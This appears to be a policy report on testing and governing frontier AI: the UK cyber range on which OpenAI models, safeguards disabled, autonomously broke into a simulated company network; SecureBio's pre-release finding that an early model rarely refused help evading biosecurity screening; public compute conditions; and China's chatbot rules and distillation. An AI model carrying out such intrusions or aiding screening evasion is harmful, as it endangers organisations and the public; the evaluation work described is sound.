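The test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model attacks by itself. In April the AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack took 32 steps along a route that the designers had deliberately left open. The institute found that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 on average.

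The new range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers planned the defences against likely attacks and left no deliberate way in. A model therefore had to find a route that the network's builders did not know about.

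The table gives the results for the three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A fault in the institute's equipment, unrelated to the model, cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

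Twelve runs may seem few, but twelve successes are hard to explain by luck. A model that solved the range 78 per cent of the time would win twelve times in a row only about once in twenty tries, since

0.78^12 ≈ 0.05.

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is therefore very probably above 78 per cent.

But the results depend on the test conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can get GPT-6.2 Astra to do. The models had no internet access. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

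A setup mistake by the institute also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They still had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The runs are therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of how well they break in from outside. This starting point is still realistic, because real attackers often get a foothold by tricking an employee. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

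The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. The institute was most struck by the models' methods. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. It regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, and it had expected the range to go unsolved for much longer.

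### What followed for OpenAI

The results supported OpenAI's own judgement of the risk but had no direct legal consequences for the company. Under OpenAI's own safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. The British institute considered its results evidence of the second ability.

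OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it released the model two weeks before the report. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity work and extra checks on people who wanted fuller access. Approved security specialists can use a less restricted version through Daybreak, where OpenAI still monitors them.

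It is hard to tell how much of this the British test caused. OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for its upcoming Astra model and was strengthening its safeguards. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other monitoring might catch some of the rest. The main improvement therefore came before anyone ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

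The official advice after the test addressed potential victims. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for all organisations. The advice is sensible, but it means that every hospital and town council with a network is expected to adjust to a decision that one company made.

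### Does voluntary testing work?

The clearest case of outside testers changing a model before release concerns biology. SecureBio, a private organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, about three weeks before launch. It tested several versions, including one with all the biological safeguards removed. When testers asked an early version for help in evading biosecurity screening, without the separate filters that OpenAI puts around its models, it rarely refused and did so less often than earlier models had. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*).

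The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so OpenAI was repairing a second line of defence. Even so, pre-release testing should work this way. The testers delivered preliminary findings within four days, and OpenAI had time to act on them. Goodwill helped, because OpenAI gave the testers versions it would never sell. A developer that fears a fine may have its lawyers deal with the testers instead of its engineers.

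Developers are least likely to cooperate when testing matters most. A developer that suspects its model will do badly, or that is racing a competitor to release, has the strongest reasons to refuse testing or to allow only a few days for it. The Congressional Research Service sees three possible gaps in the American framework: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. Officials may also struggle to do the work well because the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who will carry out some of the technical tasks.

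Another criticism would apply even if every developer took part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process can tell. A threshold set too high would exempt dangerous models from review, while one set too low would delay harmless ones.

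The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would probably catch technical errors, and it would keep the tests secret. The centres would be less independent of the government, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. CAISI would be a useful second opinion because it is not a security agency, which is also why the order gives it so small a role.

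The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be easy and would reveal nothing about the benchmarks. A bank that gets a powerful model early can find and fix its own flaws before criminals get a similar tool. Banks that are not on the list don't have this chance, and they currently have no way to find out how to qualify.

Voluntary testing is worth keeping because it has produced knowledge and at least one repair. But the SecureBio case depended on OpenAI's willingness to listen, and Mythos 5.1 shows how quickly testers can lose access. A legal right to test the most capable models, backed by a power to fine such as the AI Office's, would protect against both problems and still let developers offer more than the law requires.

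### Bills for mandatory testing

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of such a right, but none is law. The most direct is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

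The Congressional Research Service names two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before use, though it mainly addresses discrimination rather than hacking or weapons. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set out frameworks for transparency and assessment, as well as security testing of frontier models. The Senate draft of September 2026 goes further than either because it includes a power to block releases.

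The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

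## What must developers accept to use publicly funded or publicly hosted compute?

A government with compute that a developer wants can ask for testing in a contract, even where no law requires it. Many governments now buy, subsidise or host compute for their own companies and researchers. Their terms cover in detail where users come from and where their data may go, but contain almost nothing about what users' models can do.

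### Where it stands, who owns it, whose chips it uses

Officials often use "sovereign compute" to mean compute that a state owns, funds or hosts to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. How independent it is depends on the test. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) propose three in *AI Compute Sovereignty*: whether the data centre is on the country's territory, whether a company from that country owns it, and whether its AI chips come from a company based there. They applied these tests to nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the global market, counting "cloud regions", or clusters of linked data centres.

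Many countries pass the first test. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and that these 132 were in 33 countries. The chips were suitable for training in 24 of those countries, but could only run finished models in the other nine. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

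Far fewer countries pass the second test. American companies run 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Since only 26 regions are in the United States, American companies must run at least 61 abroad. Since European companies run only six, at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions have an operator from outside Europe. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which uses the same Oxford data, shows that only the United States and China also pass the third test.

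These counts ignore the size of each region. They also leave out small local cloud companies and public research supercomputers, so they make some countries look more dependent than they are. But the tests are also useful for single sites, because a site can pass one and fail the others.

| Site | Seen from | On home soil? | Home owner? | Home chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI-AI, a public supercomputer in Finland | The EU | Yes | Yes | No |
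| A Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt with Nvidia chips | Germany | Yes | No | No |
| The same data centre | The United States | No | Yes | Yes |

LUMI-AI is due to start work in the second half of 2027. Hart (2026), in *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*, reports that the EU signed the €387.8 million contract in August 2026 and that every processor will come from the American company AMD. A fourth test, based on where the chips are made, would be even harder to pass. Even the United States would mostly fail it, because TSMC makes most of America's advanced chips in Taiwan.

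Each test corresponds to a different government power. The country where the building stands can inspect it or cut off its electricity. The operator's home country can give it orders, and the chip designer's home country can attach export conditions to the chips. A developer that rents compute in Frankfurt may therefore have to satisfy two governments.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far orders to operators could reach. They used public information up to late 2024 to catalogue 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of their value. The researchers found no named operator for another 36 per cent of the value, so American companies operated three quarters of the value with a known operator (48 ÷ 64). They use investment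 as a stand-in for computing capacity and call the result an initial estimate. Even if the estimate is far off, a government can clearly pay to have a data centre at home that is run by a company bound by American law.

### Europe's AI factories

The EU provides public compute through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which it runs with 38 participating states. By June 2026 EuroHPC had 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, each consisting of a supercomputer suited to AI and staff who help companies and researchers use it.

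Access to EuroHPC JU's AI Factories is free, and the conditions are light. According to its *FAQs AI Factories*, users generally agree to acknowledge the compute in their publications, help publicise the results and write a final report. Industry has one access route, and universities, public authorities and companies doing science have another.

Larger projects get closer review. For the smallest allocations, officials check only eligibility and technical fit, within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access AI Factories*. A panel of experts evaluates large requests. Slides from ADR Association (2025), a European industry and research group, describe the science route as focused on "ethical artificial intelligence". In a related call for AI projects, EuroHPC JU lists three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. A reviewer could mark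 down a reckless proposal on any of these, but the criteria don't require anyone to test the finished model.

That is reasonable for most users, since a start-up that adapts a small model to read X-rays doesn't need a biological-weapons test. It becomes less reasonable as the computers get larger.

### The gigafactories

"AI gigafactories" are meant to be much larger. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since January 2026, allows the EU to pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, or to commit to buying computing time of the same value. Participating states must at least match this, and a group of companies pays the rest. Bidding opened on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). EuroHPC hopes for four sites with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each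 and three with at least 100,000 each, though they could start at 25,000 and 40,000 respectively.

For a developer, the regulation's main terms are these:

- It must be based in the EU or an associated country to use the EU's share of the time. Public bodies pay nothing, nor do small and growing companies for their own innovation work.
- If a user from elsewhere might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests, a board of public officials must approve its access first.
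- Projects building open frontier models can compete for free time. They must then make the models widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses.

The site's operator must send EuroHPC a yearly audit of what users did with the EU's computing time. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a June briefing labelled preliminary and non-binding, lists another set of terms. Gigafactory operators would have to keep all data inside the EU, admit users only from "like-minded countries" and screen them for security.

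The same briefing shows what failing the third test means in practice. Subcontractors must be immune to non-EU laws that apply across borders, yet any operator that buys American chips must guarantee that it complies with American restrictions on their use. Since nearly all suitable chips are American, the US government could still limit what a European company does when it rents time at a European site from a European operator.

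None of these terms is a safety duty, although the sites will be able to train very capable models. Take the smallest planned site when it first opens, with 25,000 chips. If public money pays for 34 per cent of the computing equipment, public users get about 34 per cent of the time, the equivalent of 8,500 chips. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of full speed, a single project using all of it would reach the AI Act's threshold in

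10^25 ÷ (8,500 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 3.0 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 34 days. The AI Act would then oblige the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks if it meant to put the model on the European market. So the EU does impose a safety duty on such a developer, but through a different law. The gap is a model that stays in the laboratory, since the Act largely exempts models built only for research. A clause in the access contract could cover it.

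The rule on open models is the only term in the regulation that covers what a developer must do with a finished model, and it requires the developer to share it. If the developer does this by publishing the weights, nobody can take them back, so testing the model before release becomes more important.

Global cloud companies may get easier terms than European start-ups using the same EU-backed site. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by Open Future, a group that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, analyses the final tender. Each site needs an investment of at least €4–5 billion, and European demand may not fill it at first, so the tender lets global cloud companies sign up as "anchor customers". The services they sell from the site "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty".

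The funding is also not fully secured. The EU has committed about €1 billion of a €30 billion plan (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Another €4 billion depends on the EU's budget after 2027. EuroHPC would sign the first contracts around the turn of the year under the timetable in the June briefing.

### Britain, India, South Korea and Canada

Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two publicly funded university supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. Both use American chips. Researchers and smaller companies based in Britain can apply for free computing time by describing their project and how much compute it needs. The Sovereign AI Unit, which the government set up in 2025 with up to £500 million, backs British AI companies and can offer them compute as part of its support.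 Because it aims to create strong domestic developers, it has little reason to impose conditions on them that their foreign rivals don't face.

India subsidises the use of privately owned chips. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, cloud companies offer chips through a public portal, and the state pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill. By late 2025 the portal had more than 38,000 chips at an average price of about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. Indian start-ups, universities, students and public bodies can apply. The cloud companies must provide the service from data centres in India, so the data stay in the country during processing.

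Canada's sovereign compute programme, worth about C$2 billion, uses subsidies to influence where companies rent compute, while India uses a rule on location. One part, the AI Compute Access Fund, pays up to two thirds of a small or medium-sized company's bill if it rents from a Canadian service, and up to half if it rents from a foreign one. On a bill of C$900,000, the maximum subsidy is C$150,000 lower for a foreign service. Governments use the word "sovereign" loosely. Under another part of the programme, Canada promised the developer Cohere up to C$240 million towards compute in a new Ontario data centre, which the American company CoreWeave would run with American chips.

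South Korea asks the most of developers. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, large general models that others can adapt. It gave them chips, data and money, and set regular evaluations to eliminate the weaker teams. The teams had to develop their own models rather than adapt foreign ones. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's biggest technology groups, because its model processed images with a ready-made component from Alibaba's Qwen. A second team, NC AI, left the competition at the same time.

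The Naver decision is the best evidence from any of these countries that a state can use compute to enforce a technical condition. Officials examined the model, found a component that broke the rules and excluded a powerful company. They could have excluded a company for failing a safety test in the same way. But the condition they enforced concerned the model's origin, which doesn't determine whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

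Entry to the British, Indian and Canadian schemes likewise depends on who the applicant is and what the project is for. None requires a developer to show that its model has passed a test for dangerous abilities.

### Building on American federal land

The clearest attempt to trade a public resource for safety duties was a US plan to lease federal land. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites suitable for a very large AI data centre and to lease them to private companies through a competition. The data centres were meant to be running by the end of 2027.

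The winners would have had to pay the full cost of the project, bring enough new clean power to match what they used, and buy a share of their chips from American factories. They would also have had to protect the buildings, equipment and model weights to federal standards, and work with the government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to evaluate the national-security risks of models developed on the site.

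The evaluations would have filled the gap in the chip licences, where a condition has to pass from Alder to Birch to Cedar before it reaches anyone who trains a model. A developer that leased the land itself would have made its promise directly to the government. It would also have found it very hard to leave, since it couldn't avoid a test by moving a building it had just spent billions of dollars on. In this respect, land may give a government more bargaining power than chips do.

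No data centre was built on these terms. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which kept the offer of federal land but dropped the requirements on clean power and model evaluation. The new order's main purpose is to speed up construction, and it offers quicker permits and possible financial help to data-centre projects that, for example, add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or cost at least $500 million.

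The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It expected developers to pay for building and running the data centres, arrange their power and eventually clear the sites. As the landlord, the department can still write security terms into each lease. The new order doesn't forbid a testing clause, but nothing requires one, and an official who insisted on it would slow projects that the president has ordered the government to speed up.

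### Buying only from trusted suppliers

Governments are also large customers of private cloud and AI companies, and many now want suppliers that no foreign state can give orders to. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that storing data in a local data centre often no longer satisfies them. Some insist on full control of operations and governance, and sometimes on majority local ownership.

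France already applies a demanding version of this through its SecNumCloud certificate, which public bodies generally need from a cloud supplier for their most sensitive data. The certificate limits non-European shareholders to 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. Google could not qualify by opening a data centre in Paris, so it supplies its technology to S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence group Thales. Customers contract with S3NS, and its staff run the service, but the software still comes from Google.

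The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 to create a common approach across the EU. The proposal includes criteria to help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is well enough protected from foreign control, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes four levels of assurance and an "open source first" principle for public purchases. The proposal is not yet law, and Parliament and the Council will decide on it as equals under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

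The effect on foreign companies may be modest. Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* reports the Commission's view that only a relatively small part of public-sector work may need the strictest level. The effect would depend largely on how each member state assesses its own risks.

A foreign developer that wants this business may have to make changes such as running its model in a separate European data centre, handing daily operations to a local partner, letting the customer hold the encryption keys and accepting the jurisdiction of local courts. The large cloud companies are already spending heavily on such arrangements. The CSIS paper, reprinted by the Republic of Agora (2025), puts the planned cost of Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud at €7.8 billion. It also lists private clouds installed inside a government's own data centre and cloud regions physically disconnected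 from the rest of the company's network. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products increase domestic control in some areas but often rearrange a country's dependence.

These changes can make a model harder to supervise. OpenAI, for instance, monitors the approved security specialists who use its less restricted cyber model. If a government runs a model on an isolated system, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or quickly repair a weak safeguard, and there is one more copy of the weights to steal. A preference for open source can make supervision harder still, because a developer could best satisfy it by publishing its weights. Governments have good reasons to want control over systems that run their hospitals and tax offices. But a buyer that takes control from the developer also becomes responsible for monitoring the model, and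 sovereignty rules include little about who will do it.

### Compute for safety research

Public compute contributes most directly to safety by giving researchers their own machines. When Britain announced Isambard-AI's expansion on 1 November 2023, it promised its Frontier AI Taskforce priority access. It relaunched the taskforce the next day as the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot combines public supercomputers with compute that companies donate, and its first call for proposals was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

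A university team with a few hundred chips can search a model with published weights for internal signals that precede a false answer. It can also train small models with a deliberate flaw to see whether a proposed test finds it, or remove an open model's safeguards to learn how differently the model behaves without them. The team needs chips and access to the weights but no developer's permission, and it can publish results that embarrass the developer.

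Public compute doesn't help in the same way with closed models. The British institute couldn't run GPT-6.2 Astra on its own chips, however many it had, unless OpenAI gave it the weights.

Governments also don't always pay what it takes to keep research independent of AI developers. The British institute's Alignment Project, launched in 2025 to fund outside research, offers grantees cloud computing from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. This doesn't make the research unsound, but using public machines would avoid the question of whether it is independent.

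### Does public compute give a state bargaining power?

*Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues that countries outside the American and Chinese "duopoly" should pool a modest amount of compute, enough to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible. If a state has nothing to fall back on, whoever controls the chips and models can ignore its rules when they matter most.

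The events of June 2026 support part of this. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone, a European hospital that relied on it had no say. With public chips and an open model ready to run on them, the hospital could have carried on, perhaps with a worse service. A state with that backup can also tell a foreign developer to obey its law or leave. But it has this power because it can do without the developer, which is different from having something the developer needs.

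The leading developers don't need public compute. If all seven gigafactories reach full size, they will have about 600,000 H100-equivalents, with roughly 200,000 for public use. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind alone had between 1.0 and 2.5 million at the end of 2025, and the gigafactories will take years to finish. A condition on European public compute would not make Google change anything. Large developers may even be able to set conditions for the gigafactories, since the operators need large customers to pay for the buildings and the tender's terms have already been relaxed to attract them.

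The other objection is that states competing for AI companies will drop any condition that their rivals don't impose. Some evidence supports this. The United States dropped its evaluation requirement for federal land within seven months, and its approvals of chips for the Gulf states came with security and reporting terms but no published safety test. Still, it was a new president with different views who revoked Biden's order, and there is no sign that another country had offered developers a better deal. South Korea kept its condition even though it lost Naver as a result. It could do so because it had more good applicants than it could support and the teams wanted what it was offering.

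A state's power over developers therefore depends on how much they want its compute and what alternatives they have. It is strong over universities, start-ups and national champions, and very weak over the few companies that train the most capable models. Brookings (2026) recommends that most countries aim for "managed interdependence", using several suppliers, common technical standards and their own purchasing rather than trying to own every layer. That advice also suits safety duties, because a large health service that buys AI for a whole country can require test results from a developer that would never apply for time on the country's supercomputer.

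Conditions on public compute would still be worth having, because training is growing more efficient, and a public allocation that produces a middling model today will produce a dangerous one later. A sensible rule would exempt small projects and require any team that gets enough compute to approach 10^25 operations to test its model before sharing it. In Europe, most of these teams would have to do such tests anyway before selling the model, so the condition would add little work.

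## How does China join control of compute to duties on its AI companies?

The Chinese government has more power over its AI developers than any European ministry has over its own. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI can't get as many advanced chips as they want, and officials in Beijing decide which foreign chips they may import. These companies also can't offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until regulators approve it. The government could easily combine these powers by making access to chips conditional on safety tests. So far it has used its power over imports mainly to build up a domestic chip industry, and its power over chatbot releases mainly to control the content that chatbots produce.

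### Planned data centres and rationed Nvidia chips

In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a plan for eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, partly to move computing work to western provinces with cheap electricity. Cities subsidise companies that rent chips. In July 2025, for example, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of compute vouchers that pay part of a company's rental bill.

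This help increasingly depends on who made the chips. According to press reports in November 2025, some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Officials had also told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips and to remove them from projects less than 30 per cent complete.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that also approves chatbots, put pressure on private companies. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in a chip made for the Chinese market, and in September it reportedly told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. Official pressure over chips can hinder AI development. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with official encouragement, failed repeatedly, and went back to using Nvidia's chips for training.

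China therefore kept control over purchases of H200 chips after the American government agreed to their sale in January 2026. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies short of training compute, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

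James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. Each company is understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but must keep most of them outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

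A Chinese company now needs permission from both the American and Chinese governments to import American AI chips, and the Chinese government appears to be stricter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that American officials approved these Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. If the total that China admits stays below 200,000, it will be less than a quarter of the number the Americans approved. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

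The known terms of a Chinese import approval cover the number of chips and the reasons for buying them, but no reported term covers testing the models that companies will train.

### How a chatbot gets its registration number

The main duties on developers come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company only researches or uses internally. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost any popular chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the regulator. The legal term is "filing", but in practice it works as approval before launch.

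Suppose Willow, a fictional start-up in Hangzhou, has trained a model and wants to launch a chatbot. The steps below use figures from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard with much the same tests replaced that document in November 2025.

1. Willow checks its training data. Staff read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
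2. It compiles at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It puts 1,000 of the questions to the model, which may give at most 100 unacceptable answers.
3. It tests refusals in both directions. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.
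4. Willow sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration its self-assessment, user agreement, data-labelling rules, keyword list and test questions.
5. Provincial officials try out the model themselves and pass the file to the national office, which can ask for changes.
6. If the national office accepts the filing, Willow gets a number that it must display in its product.

A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler procedure with the local office. By the end of 2024, the national office had accepted 302 services, and local offices had registered 105 apps.

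Most of this is content control, with some consumer protection. The 31 risks include subverting state power, separatism, pornography, discrimination, stealing business secrets and invading privacy. Two concern unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list leaves out the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a network. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

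The procedure can still have some use for safety. Willow has to build a test set, measure its model and show the results to an official who can stop the launch, which is more than SB 53 requires in California. The regulator could add 300 questions on pathogens next month without a new law. But a question-and-answer test would miss a lot, because a model that refuses to explain an attack may still carry one out when someone gives it software tools and a harmless-sounding task.

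### Labels, fines and extreme risks

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both in a way people can notice and in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these labels when users post the files. The rule helps people recognise fakes and officials trace them, but it does not limit what a model can do.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. Its new Article 20 commits the state to building computing infrastructure and training data, and in the same sentence to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This is the closest Chinese law comes to joining compute with safety, but the article is a statement of policy, so a developer can't violate it. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million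 yuan, about $1.4 million.

China addresses extreme AI risks mostly in non-binding documents. In September 2025, the standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses people losing control of AI and AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed commitments through an industry alliance to set up safety teams and test their models by trying to make them misbehave.

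| Measure | What it asks of developers | Kind of duty | Force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Test and file a public service before launch | Content control, reporting, some safety | Binding; officials can suspend the service |
| Labelling measures (2025) | Mark AI-generated content | Content control | Binding |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Protect networks; no specific test for AI models | Security | Binding; fines up to 10 million yuan |
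| Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guard against weapons misuse and loss of control | Safety | Advice |
| Industry commitments (2024) | Set up safety teams and test models | Safety | Voluntary |
| Import approval for H200s (2026) | State the number of chips and the reasons | Reporting | No approval, no chips |

A large part of the table concerns content, and the duties that deal directly with dangerous abilities are the ones without penalties.

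### Working with too few chips

Developers who can't buy enough American chips have rented them abroad, but the American rule of November 2026 now limits how many they can rent without a licence. They have also tried to get more out of each chip. Moonshot claims that the design of its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, gives 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The figure depends on how one measures intelligence, but Moonshot had a motive to save compute, because a shortage forced it to stop taking new subscribers, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

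That shortage also makes publishing a model's weights more attractive. A company that can't serve all its customers can let other companies run the model on their own chips, and still gain users and a reputation. Chip controls may therefore have encouraged the form of release that states find hardest to supervise. Chinese developers also publish weights to attract foreign customers who would hesitate to send data to Beijing.

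Distillation gives a company some of the benefit of compute that somebody else has paid for. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), a former Alibaba engineer described the appeal as getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use.

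One of the papers shows how cheap it can be. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example had 5,000 tokens and the model went through them once, the training took about

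6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (5.4 × 10^7) ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 operations,

which equals one H100 running for about sixteen hours at 40 per cent of full speed. Alibaba had trained the original model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took more than 300,000 times as much.

Distillation makes chip controls less effective, because no compute threshold or chip licence would detect a job that small. But chips still matter, because the researchers needed Alibaba's finished model to start with, and distillation passes on only some of the stronger model's skills. The researchers warned that relying on it too heavily would leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

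### The American advisory of September 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, were distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April a White House official, Michael Kratsios, repeated the charge and added that distillation can remove a model's guardrails. A student model trained only on useful answers may never learn when its teacher would have refused.

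On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI stated in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams of developers. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

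The advisory recommends that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. It imposes no legal duty.

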